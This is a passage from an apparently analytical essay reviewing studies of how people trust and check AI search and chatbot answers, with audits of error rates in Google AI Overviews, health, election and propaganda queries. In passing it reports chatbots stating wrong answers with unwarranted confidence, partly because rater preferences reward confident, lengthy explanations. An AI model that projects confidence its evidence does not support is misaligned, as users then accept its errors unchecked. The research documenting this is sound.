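In *A New Era of Online Search?* (2025), Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues gave about 1,500 Americans either ChatGPT or Google and asked them to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. ChatGPT users were faster and more often correct. The accuracy gap was especially large for theme parks, where the relevant facts were harder to find. The team's own account of the work, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, reports that 59% of ChatGPT users chose the correct park, compared with 39% of Google users. Only 12% of ChatGPT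 users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of Google users. Participants nevertheless said they would rather use Google in future, partly out of habit and trust.

Since 41% of ChatGPT users chose the wrong park and so few looked elsewhere, many probably accepted wrong answers. But it isn't obvious that they should have checked. The natural check was a Google search, and most people who relied on Google also got the answer wrong. In the rule's terms, *d* was low and *c* was high.

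In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's Bing Chat with its ordinary search engine, Bing. Bing Chat took less effort and gave a better experience, and users found it no less credible. According to Yazan and colleagues' account of the study, users performed no differently with the two tools across the 24 tasks but felt more successful with Bing Chat. That supports the claim that AI search saves work without reducing accuracy, but it also suggests that people can feel more successful without getting better results.

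Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again. In the first trial, of 1,147 people, some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The chatbot group took 17.9 minutes on average and the search group 19.8. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers work, concluded that chatbots "left people better informed, not worse".

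The two tools may not be equally effective. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26 and the difference between the tools was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval was wider than the range they had defined in advance as negligible, so the trial found no statistically significant difference but did not establish that the tools were equivalent. Chatbot research could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than internet search to about 50% more effective.

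A second trial used versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to support users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed users' beliefs in true and false statements more than the ordinary version did. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, a persuasive AI convinced many students of wrong answers. One likely reason is that their AI was told to argue for particular false answers, whereas a chatbot can argue for a political position while getting most of its facts right.

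Luettgau and colleagues also didn't plant errors, so their averages can't show how people responded when a chatbot was wrong. The trials do show that the chatbots' errors were too rare, or too unpersuasive, to leave people worse informed overall. The chatbots were an older kind, and most could not search the web.

Using a chatbot does not always raise confidence more than using a search engine. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help before asking them about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ meaningfully from Google users in learning or confidence. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered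 in-depth questions better than voters who used a traditional digital guide, and were less overconfident. This result is encouraging, though answering from one official guide is easier than answering from the whole web.

In at least one experiment, chat alone did worse than ordinary filters. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose a live event using filters, a chat assistant or both, then said how much cash they would take in place of the event. The average was $27.93 with filters, $24.97 with chat alone and $30.44 with both. Chat alone also took longer and left people less satisfied. The experiment did not test accuracy, but it shows that AI search does not always save effort.

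### Whether people know when to check

The defence works only if users know roughly how often the tool errs and check more when the stakes or their doubts are higher. The error rate is hard to learn from ordinary use. Suppose a tool gets 10% of answers wrong, and a user checks one answer in five and catches half the errors in those. The user will notice one error per hundred answers. Someone who took that figure as the error rate would think the tool errs a tenth as often as it does, and by the break-even rule would check even less.

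Before the main task, participants in the maze studies practised with the AI and learned at once whether each answer was right. The AI was wrong in a fifth of the practice mazes. The best evidence that people rely on AI strategically therefore comes from people who had already seen how often it was wrong.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The survey shows that users know the tools make mistakes, since 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, though for 27% this had happened only rarely. They may still underestimate or overestimate how often the tools are wrong, because they could report only the errors they noticed, and a respondent who said "sometimes" could mean one AI answer in five or one in a hundred. Even so, 95.4% were at least somewhat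 confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was accurate.

In the same survey, 94.7% said they verified AI answers some of the time. Only 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. On its face, this is what we would expect if most reliance were reasonable, since sensible users would check some answers and not others. Their stated reasons for checking also fit: 58.5% chose wanting to be accurate for their own purposes, 52.2% chose wanting to be accurate before sharing the information, and 38.9% chose an important or high-stakes subject. In eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held before the survey, one person wanted the AI to show its confidence as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself". Another said they probably wouldn't read a source when in a rush, even after clicking on it.

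But the 94.7% figure sets a low bar. The survey listed seven ways of checking, including talking to a friend and asking the AI to rate its own confidence, and someone who occasionally did one of these could count as verifying. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish a person who checks one answer in fifty from a person who checks every medical answer. Respondents were also evenly split on whether they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, averaging 3.10 on a five-point scale. When a survey reported in Euro Security's *Internet search in transition* asked a different question, only 57% of people who search with AI said they check its answers before using them. People may also overstate how careful they are. And if the defence is that people save their effort for important questions, 38.9% is not a high share to say that high stakes prompt them to check.

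There is a little direct evidence that people check AI answers selectively. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), 22 people could use web search, an AI chat or both to complete four tasks. They tended to use chat alone when they knew the topic and already felt sure of the answer. On the two harder tasks, 59% and 73% used both tools. This is a sensible way to divide effort, but the sample was small, and participants' doubts came from what they knew before they searched, not from anything in the AI's reply.

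Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the user rather than on the answer. Some people checked whatever the chatbot told them, and others trusted it by default. Neither habit focuses checking on the doubtful answers, where nearly all the benefit of checking came from in the example of 100 answers.

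## Whether people are less confident when the AI is wrong

Users' confidence can help them decide which answers to check only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Several research teams have asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, then compared the ratings for right and wrong answers. People are usually less sure when the answer is wrong, but only slightly.

### Reading a chatbot's answers

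Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions with four options, they measured the model's confidence as the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o give a short answer and then label that answer true or false, and they used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For the trivia questions, they were instructed not to look anything up.

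The researchers call the difference between people's calibration and the model's the calibration gap. People judging GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error of about 0.29, much higher than the model's, mostly because they overestimated how likely its answers were to be correct. The choice of questions explains part of this. The researchers sampled questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have guessed too high.

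The discrimination gap, the difference in how well people and models separate right answers from wrong ones, is harder to explain this way. A reader who expected too much of the model could still have rated its wrong answers below its right ones. But readers' AUCs were barely above chance, while the models' were at least 0.75. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for others, with no good evidence of a real difference.

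The models' scores are typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gathers published results on realistic factual questions and finds that AUCs for models' confidence signals mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, using such a signal to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard more than half of its correct answers.

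### Solving problems with an AI's help

Other experiments measure people's confidence in their own final answer after consulting an AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with access to ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per problem.

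People using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average, slightly fewer than ChatGPT did alone (13.65) and well above the 9.45 that 3,543 people had managed without AI in an earlier study. But they believed they had solved 16.50. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 36 people, confidence was no better than chance as a guide to which answers were right.

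Most participants did little to test what ChatGPT told them. Only 3,074 of the 11,944 messages sent were not copies of the question, and 59% of participants said they relied on ChatGPT heavily. According to Aalto University's summary of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

A second study added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately. The 245 people with AI solved 13.31 problems on average and thought they had solved 17.13. The 207 people without it solved 9.71 and thought they had solved 13.62. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems, and their AUCs were almost identical (0.62 and 0.61). The new control group did not support the first study's suggestion, based on a comparison with earlier no-AI data, that AI users' bias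 was about twice as large. AI improved people's scores but left their self-assessment about as poor as it was without AI. This fits the later title but is not evidence that AI made their judgement worse.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, reports a similar pattern. On a six-question final test, the average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with an AI assistant, with no significant difference across the five conditions. These averages leave out nearly half of each group, because AUC can't be calculated for someone who gets every question right or every question wrong. Participants in every condition slightly underestimated their scores, so overestimation is not universal.

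*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a harder test of judgement, with ten logic problems chosen so that the AI got only five right. The 559 participants saw either the AI's answer alone, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or its full reasoning followed by the answer. They scored between 5.5 and 6.2 on average, so they caught some of the AI's errors, but their confidence differed little between right and wrong answers.

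| Experiment and group | Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones (points out of 100) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, first study, with AI | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| Second study, with AI | 3.4 | 0.62 |
| Second study, without AI | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| *Explaining Too Much?*, answer only | 6.5 | 0.59 |
| Answer with summary | 6.2 | 0.59 |
| Full reasoning first | 4.7 | 0.56 |

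### What a small difference is worth

Suppose a user has the 100 answers from the earlier example, ten of them wrong, and checks the 20 that feel least certain. Assume that the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.62, the user would find about three of the ten errors, compared with two if the 20 answers were chosen at random. With an AUC of 0.78, about what GPT-4o's own probabilities achieved, the user would find between five and six.

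In the earlier example, eight of the ten errors were among the 20 doubtful answers, which would require an AUC of about 0.92. That user's total cost was £72, compared with £100 for checking nothing. With an AUC of 0.62, the total is £96, so acting on people's doubts is worthwhile but saves very little. This weakens the claim that users can safely accept most answers and check only the suspicious ones.

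Users can also decide which answers to check based on the stakes or how obscure the topic is, even if they have no doubts about the answers themselves.

### Asking for advice, and checking it

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a more open-ended task. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each plan. Before and after each task, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

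People asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. Those who asked submitted plans that covered 55% of the steps in a reference answer, compared with 27% for those who declined. But only 15% of their plans included the deleted step, compared with 30% of the plans from those who declined.

Among people who asked for AI advice, those with more self-confidence produced slightly less complete plans. Among people who declined it, those with more self-confidence tended to produce more complete plans, and the researchers conclude that AI advice disrupts calibration. The evidence for this is thin, because the relationship among people who declined advice could not be distinguished from zero and the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.046). The less complete plans may also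 have a less worrying explanation. Self-confident people copied less of the AI's text, which was so detailed that anyone who departed from it was likely to leave out steps.

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, so who got advice did not depend on who wanted it. This time, people with more confidence in themselves wrote more complete plans, and receiving advice did not detectably change that link. The loss of calibration in the first study may therefore have come from differences between people who chose to ask for advice and people who didn't.

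Advice still made people less likely to include the deleted steps. Those who received it included 18% of them, compared with 25% for those who planned alone. Confidence in the AI did not predict who would include the steps in either study. Self-confidence predicted this only in the second study.

The researchers treat it as a sign of checking when someone includes a step that was deleted from the AI's plan. But people who planned alone had no AI plan to check, and they included more of those steps because they thought of them themselves. A missing step is also harder to notice than a false statement, since nothing looks wrong. The result is stronger evidence that seeing an AI's plan narrows what people think of than it is that confident users skip checks.

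### Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself

People can be overconfident in an AI answer because they overrate the tool or their own ability to judge the answer. Someone who overrates the tool would accept the answer without much thought, while someone who overrates their own judgment would examine it, find nothing wrong and feel reassured.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants who had seen no results predicted that an AI would beat them by 3.0 questions on a 12-question trivia set, and that another person would beat them by only 0.8. Their prediction about the AI partly reflected a modest view of their own ability, and expecting it to do better gave them a sensible reason to defer to it.

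*Explaining Too Much?* measured participants' confidence in the model's answers and in their own after each problem, in the two groups that saw the AI's reasoning. Participants who saw the full reasoning were 78% sure of the model's answers and 81% sure of their own. Those who saw summaries were 77% sure of the model's and 83% sure of their own. The model was right half the time and the participants 55% to 61% of the time. Participants were right to think that they had improved on the AI, but their confidence in both sets of answers was more than 20 points too high.

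Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to prevent this. In both earlier studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by slightly more. In *Explaining Too Much?*, people who said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when using AI also overestimated their scores by slightly more. The correlations are weak (0.15 to 0.21), but they are a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how critically they read AI answers.

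A warning that chatbots make mistakes addresses only what users believe about the tool. Users who already accept the warning but feel able to spot the mistakes have no reason to change how they use it.

### Wording, length and ease

The simplest explanation for users' lack of doubt is that the AI's answers express none. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Readers' confidence fell at each lower level of stated certainty. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence, both gaps narrowed. But participants did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them identify the right one.

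The researchers suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their probabilities justify. Developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour long, detailed explanations. And once a model has stated an answer, the most probable next text may be a justification of that answer.

Across the three models, longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, although the answer was the same. Readers apparently took the amount of text as a sign of quality. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest, which gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty, had a median of about nine. The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

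Length had less effect on people who were solving problems for themselves. In *Explaining Too Much?*, adding a summary to GPT-5's answer raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 out of 5 but did not clearly change accuracy or people's confidence in their own answers. Participants who saw the full reasoning were the most overconfident and the least accurate. But that group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see its answer, so the extra text may not explain the difference.

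The same experiment tested whether a smooth, enjoyable exchange leads people to think they have done well. Both kinds of reasoning made the tool more interesting and exciting to use, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores by more. Trust did not help predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. This fits the idea that people mistake fluency for competence, but the effect was small. Participants also rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have given higher ratings for that reason.

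How easily people get an answer may also affect their confidence in it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes "metacognitive laziness", in which people, especially novices, monitor their work less because instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts them to do so. Someone who gets a figure in two seconds has less reason to wonder whether it is right than someone who struggled to find it.

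The control group in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues is evidence against any strong version of this account. Those participants solved every problem unaided and presumably felt the full difficulty. They were less confident than the AI users, at 78 on right answers and 73 on wrong ones compared with 86 and 83. But they also got fewer answers right, so they overestimated just as much, and they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Effort seems to lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

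### Mistaking found information for one's own knowledge

The last proposed cause is that searching the internet inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge, an effect Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported in *Searching for Explanations*. The usual interpretation is that searchers lose track of where information came from and mistake it for their own knowledge. According to Colombatto and colleagues, later work found that people also take the speed of an internet search as a sign of how well they will remember the information themselves.

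*Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments that suggest chatbots do not have the same effect, which would make users surer of themselves after each answer, right or wrong. In the first, looking up information with a search engine raised people's opinion of their own memory and thinking, but using a conversational agent did not. In the second, a humanlike agent may even have lowered it, compared with a less humanlike agent or with thinking unaided. The paper's explanation is that a conversation makes it clear that the knowledge belongs to someone or something else.

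Other results are mixed. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's self-confidence, but in their randomised study, average self-confidence after the task did not differ between people with and without advice (p = 0.999). They base this conclusion on a weaker link between ratings before and after the task. The rise in confidence in the AI was much clearer, so participants credited the tool at least partly. Advice that had no effect on their confidence about a later event was also unlikely to have changed their view of their abilities in general.

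In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, 31 people described ChatGPT as a partner, using phrases such as "we did this". They thought they had solved 18.2 problems on average, compared with 16.8 among those who said they had relied on it heavily, although both groups had solved about 13. This suggests that people don't always distinguish their own work from the AI's when they use it in conversation, but the partner group was small and the researchers saw no meaningful difference between the ways of using ChatGPT.

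An AI summary above a list of links appears on a search page but reads like a reply, so it's unclear which of these findings applies to it. None of the findings shows that people take credit for wrong answers more readily than for right ones. Taking undue credit could make users overconfident in general, but it can't by itself explain why they don't doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### The missing measurement

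To help settle the dispute, researchers most need to record people's confidence in each answer while they search normally, using a tool that makes its own mistakes at its usual rate. Each experiment so far lacks part of this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models often got wrong, and their trivia participants could not look anything up. Logic problems, unlike most searches, contain everything needed to solve them. The video experiment, which found flat confidence ratings, was closer to real search, but its deceptive assistant was nearly always wrong. Yazan and colleagues let people use the web and rate every answer, but made half the chatbot's answers wrong.

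Users' confidence could track accuracy better or worse when errors occur naturally than when researchers plant them. If a tool fails mostly on obscure subjects, users may already feel unsure about those subjects, so their confidence would track accuracy better than it does in experiments. But if the tool repeats popular misconceptions, users may be most confident in its wrong answers.

Rare errors are also hard to study. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and one person rates 100 of its answers. Only about ten will be wrong, so a measured AUC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way, too wide to show whether the person was less confident in the wrong answers. Researchers can plant more errors, but then the tool no longer behaves like the real one. They could instead have 500 people make 20 searches each, which would produce about 1,000 wrong answers, enough for a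 precise average, but they would have to establish the right answer to all 10,000 queries.

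## How often the tools are wrong outside experiments

Defenders of reliance object that experimenters plant far more errors than people encounter in ordinary use. Several groups have tried to measure the tools' actual accuracy (*a* in the formula) by testing the public versions on sets of questions. The error rates they found range from 0% to more than a third, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

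### Short factual questions

The best-known audit comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that ran 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. One wrong overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986.

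The questions came from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built from questions with a single, unchanging answer. Google objected that some of the test's own answers are wrong and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". The first objection seems minor, since Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a version that Google corrected. The second is stronger because, as Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the question writers had to find questions on which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 made things up. Many everyday searches are presumably easier. But SimpleQA also leaves out questions with no single right answer, and an overview can mislead on those too.

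The New York Times estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying the error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year. As Ortiz points out, not every search produces an overview. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), only 13.7% produced one. At that rate, a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour instead of 51 million. Neither figure is reliable, because neither SimpleQA questions nor trending searches are typical of all searches.

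### False answers and unsupported citations

Some audits measure whether an answer is true, and others measure whether the cited page supports it. A claim can pass either test and fail the other. When a BBC journalist published a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, Google repeated the claim and cited the made-up championship, so its answer was false but matched its source. The Star describes another case in which Google linked to the right page, a list of Classical Music Hall of Fame members that included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

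Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. They counted 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, when according to the source it would only loop around it.

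Some of these claims were probably true. The researchers did not collect posts from social media or YouTube, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures also changed between the search and when the researchers saved the cited page, so a correct temperature could look like a contradiction. In a sample of 100 verdicts, however, human reviewers agreed with the model on 98.

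Oumi found that a third of all claims were unsupported, a much higher share than Xu and colleagues reported. Its test was stricter because it compared each claim only with the passage that Google had highlighted on the cited page. A claim supported two paragraphs further down would fail Oumi's test but pass the one Xu and colleagues used. By February, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. About half of all overviews gave the right answer but included at least one claim, perhaps a side detail, that the highlighted passages did not support.

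Between October and February, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, while accuracy also rose. Accuracy and support can therefore move in opposite directions, and an unsupported rate of one in nine does not mean that *a* is 89%. Poor support still makes errors harder to catch, because a user who clicks on the link may find nothing that confirms or contradicts the claim.

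### Health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues measured both truth and support in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, which returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote criteria for each question, covering what a good answer should include and often what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews because checking 41,180 criteria by hand was not feasible. On a sample of earlier examples, it had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

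The error rate depends heavily on the criterion used. Where the marking scheme included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. One such claim was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check evidently misses errors that an expert knows to look for, although the 22.2% covers only questions where experts expected an error.

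Missing information was a bigger problem than false statements. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, and even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for omissions. The marking schemes suit longer chatbot replies, so short summaries may score unfairly low. When a question described an emergency, 94.9% of overviews referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

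Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages backed 56.7% of the cited statements that they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of its sources said so. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 94.8% of health claims had support. The gap may be due to the different software the two teams used to judge support, or to Xu and colleagues' sample, which had only 74 health overviews, all on trending topics. Agnoli and colleagues also point out that the earlier audit's questions were much simpler. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, well-supported overviews scored no better on the physicians' criteria than poorly supported ones, and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest.

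### Elections and propaganda

Measured error rates can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90%.

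The States United Democracy Center, which also tests election answers, found far fewer errors. Between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the share of answers with a verifiable factual error fell from 6.9% to zero for Google's AI and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the center's questions about races for governor. A voter who relied on such a list could overlook a candidate even if everything in the answer was true.

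Local voting rules are a particular difficulty because they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes the largest test of election answers, which covered 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 races. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and the answers to English and Spanish questions also differed significantly.

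Most audits don't compare AI tools with ordinary search, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?"), and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

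The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and the other answers included muddled ones as well as plain failures. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. To compare the tools, NPR counted only complete failures. For a search engine, that meant every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not.

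The test used only 30 questions, which Google called "rare", so the ranking of products is uncertain. The measure also favored search engines, because a results page passed if it had a single sound link, even if the user never clicked on it. The chatbots still did better, so a user who distrusts them and turns to a list of links is not always safer.

Error rates can include refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time. Most of the difference arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is unhelpful but gives the user nothing false to accept.

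| Audit | Questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Short factual questions | Wrong answer to the question asked | 9% |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | Claim not supported by the highlighted passage | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim not supported by the cited pages | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | Cited statement not supported by the cited pages | about 43% |
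| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | Failed a general check for factual errors | 6.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health, where physicians had named a claim to avoid | Contained such a claim | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| States United Democracy Center | Elections | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| NPR | State propaganda | Chatbot did not clearly debunk the story | about 25% |

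Only the rates for false answers can be used as estimates of 1 − *a*, and even these cannot be averaged into one figure for AI search. It is reasonable to assume 90% accuracy for simple factual questions, though the true figure may be higher. For questions about health, voting rules or a disputed news story, it could be much lower.

### What users believe about the error rate

Surveys rarely measure how often people think AI answers are wrong. They measure trust, which also depends on what people use the answers for. Two people may both think a chatbot is right nine times in ten, but the one who uses it to choose restaurants may call it trustworthy while the one who asks it about drug doses may not. Trust ratings on a five-point scale also don't convert into percentages. An average near the middle, as in the survey by Warren and colleagues, would fit a belief that the tools are right 70%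 of the time or 95% of the time.

The same survey found that 81% of users had received a false answer in the previous month. This is closer to a measure of errors, but it too is consistent with very different error rates. Suppose everyone asks 50 questions a month. An 81% chance of noticing at least one error then means that people notice errors in about 3.3% of answers. The tool could be wrong 3.3% of the time with users catching every error, or wrong 10% of the time with users catching a third. It would be better to ask users how many of their last hundred answers were probably wrong, preferably with separate estimates for health, news and shopping.

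Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School told Ortiz that many users accept that AI Overviews are right 90% of the time but assume that each of their own queries falls within that 90%. The assumption makes some sense for a single answer, which is likely to be right. But if errors are independent, the chance that 20 such answers in a row are all right is about 12%.

Experience rarely corrects these beliefs, because most wrong answers have no visible consequence. Someone who reads that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 will probably never need the right year. A parent who follows wrong advice to keep a child awake after a minor bump on the head will usually see the child recover, and may credit the advice.

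Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, caught an error in a Google AI overview, The Star reported. After seeing a news story about the widow of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, he asked Google when Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi knew this was wrong from the story he had just read, and a headline directly below the overview also mentioned the death. Few searches come with two such corrections. Users with no prior knowledge won't notice the same kind of error if the links below agree with the overview or don't address the question.

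### The same user with a less accurate tool

The earlier example of a thousand searches used a tool that was right 90% of the time. Suppose the same user now meets a tool that is right half the time, as in several of the experiments, and behaves exactly as before. The user accepts 95% of right results and 80% of wrong ones, and finds the right answer after 70% of justified rejections. The accuracy formula then gives:

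**0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.475 + 0.070 = 0.545**

User accuracy is 54.5%, against 86.9% with the better tool.

| Per thousand searches | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results the user accepts | 80 | 400 |
| Right results the user rejects | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong results the user rejects and replaces with the right answer | 14 | 70 |
| Searches that end with the right answer | 869 | 545 |
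| The same, if the user had accepted everything | 900 | 500 |
| Average confidence | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 2.9 points | 34.5 points |

The user's confidence in right and wrong results hasn't changed, and the two still differ by two points. But the ratings that looked well calibrated with the better tool now look very overconfident. An experimenter who sets the error rate at 50% therefore fixes much of the calibration result in advance.

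Doubting some results lowers this user's accuracy with the better tool, but with the worse one it yields 45 more right answers per thousand than accepting everything. The two approaches are equally accurate for this user when the tool is right about 74% of the time. Training that halved how often the user accepts wrong results would raise accuracy by 14 points with the worse tool, five times as much as with the better one. A trial that plants many errors can therefore make a remedy look much more useful than it would be in daily life.

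This is the strongest part of the planted-error objection, but it applies only where the tool is very accurate. Error rates vary by topic and product. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the propaganda stories, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates were nearly always incomplete. Someone who mostly gets good answers may still ask a few questions each month on which the tool is wrong at least as often as in the planted-error experiments. An experiment with a 50% error rate may be a fair model of those questions, though it is a poor model of the person's whole month.

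### Whether people accept more errors when errors are rare

The calculation above assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the tool is. But they may accept a larger share of wrong results when wrong results are rarer, just as people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Acceptance rates measured in the laboratory would then underestimate how often people accept wrong results from a more accurate tool in ordinary use.

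This could happen without any carelessness, under the earlier rule about when a check is worth making. The shopper in that example should check when the chance of an error is above 12%, and each check catches half of all errors. The shopper therefore checks every answer from a tool that is wrong half the time and accepts 50% of its errors, but checks no answers from a tool that is wrong 9% of the time and accepts all of its errors. Someone who applied the 50% acceptance rate from the laboratory to the second tool would predict 45 accepted errors per thousand searches, but the true number would be 90.

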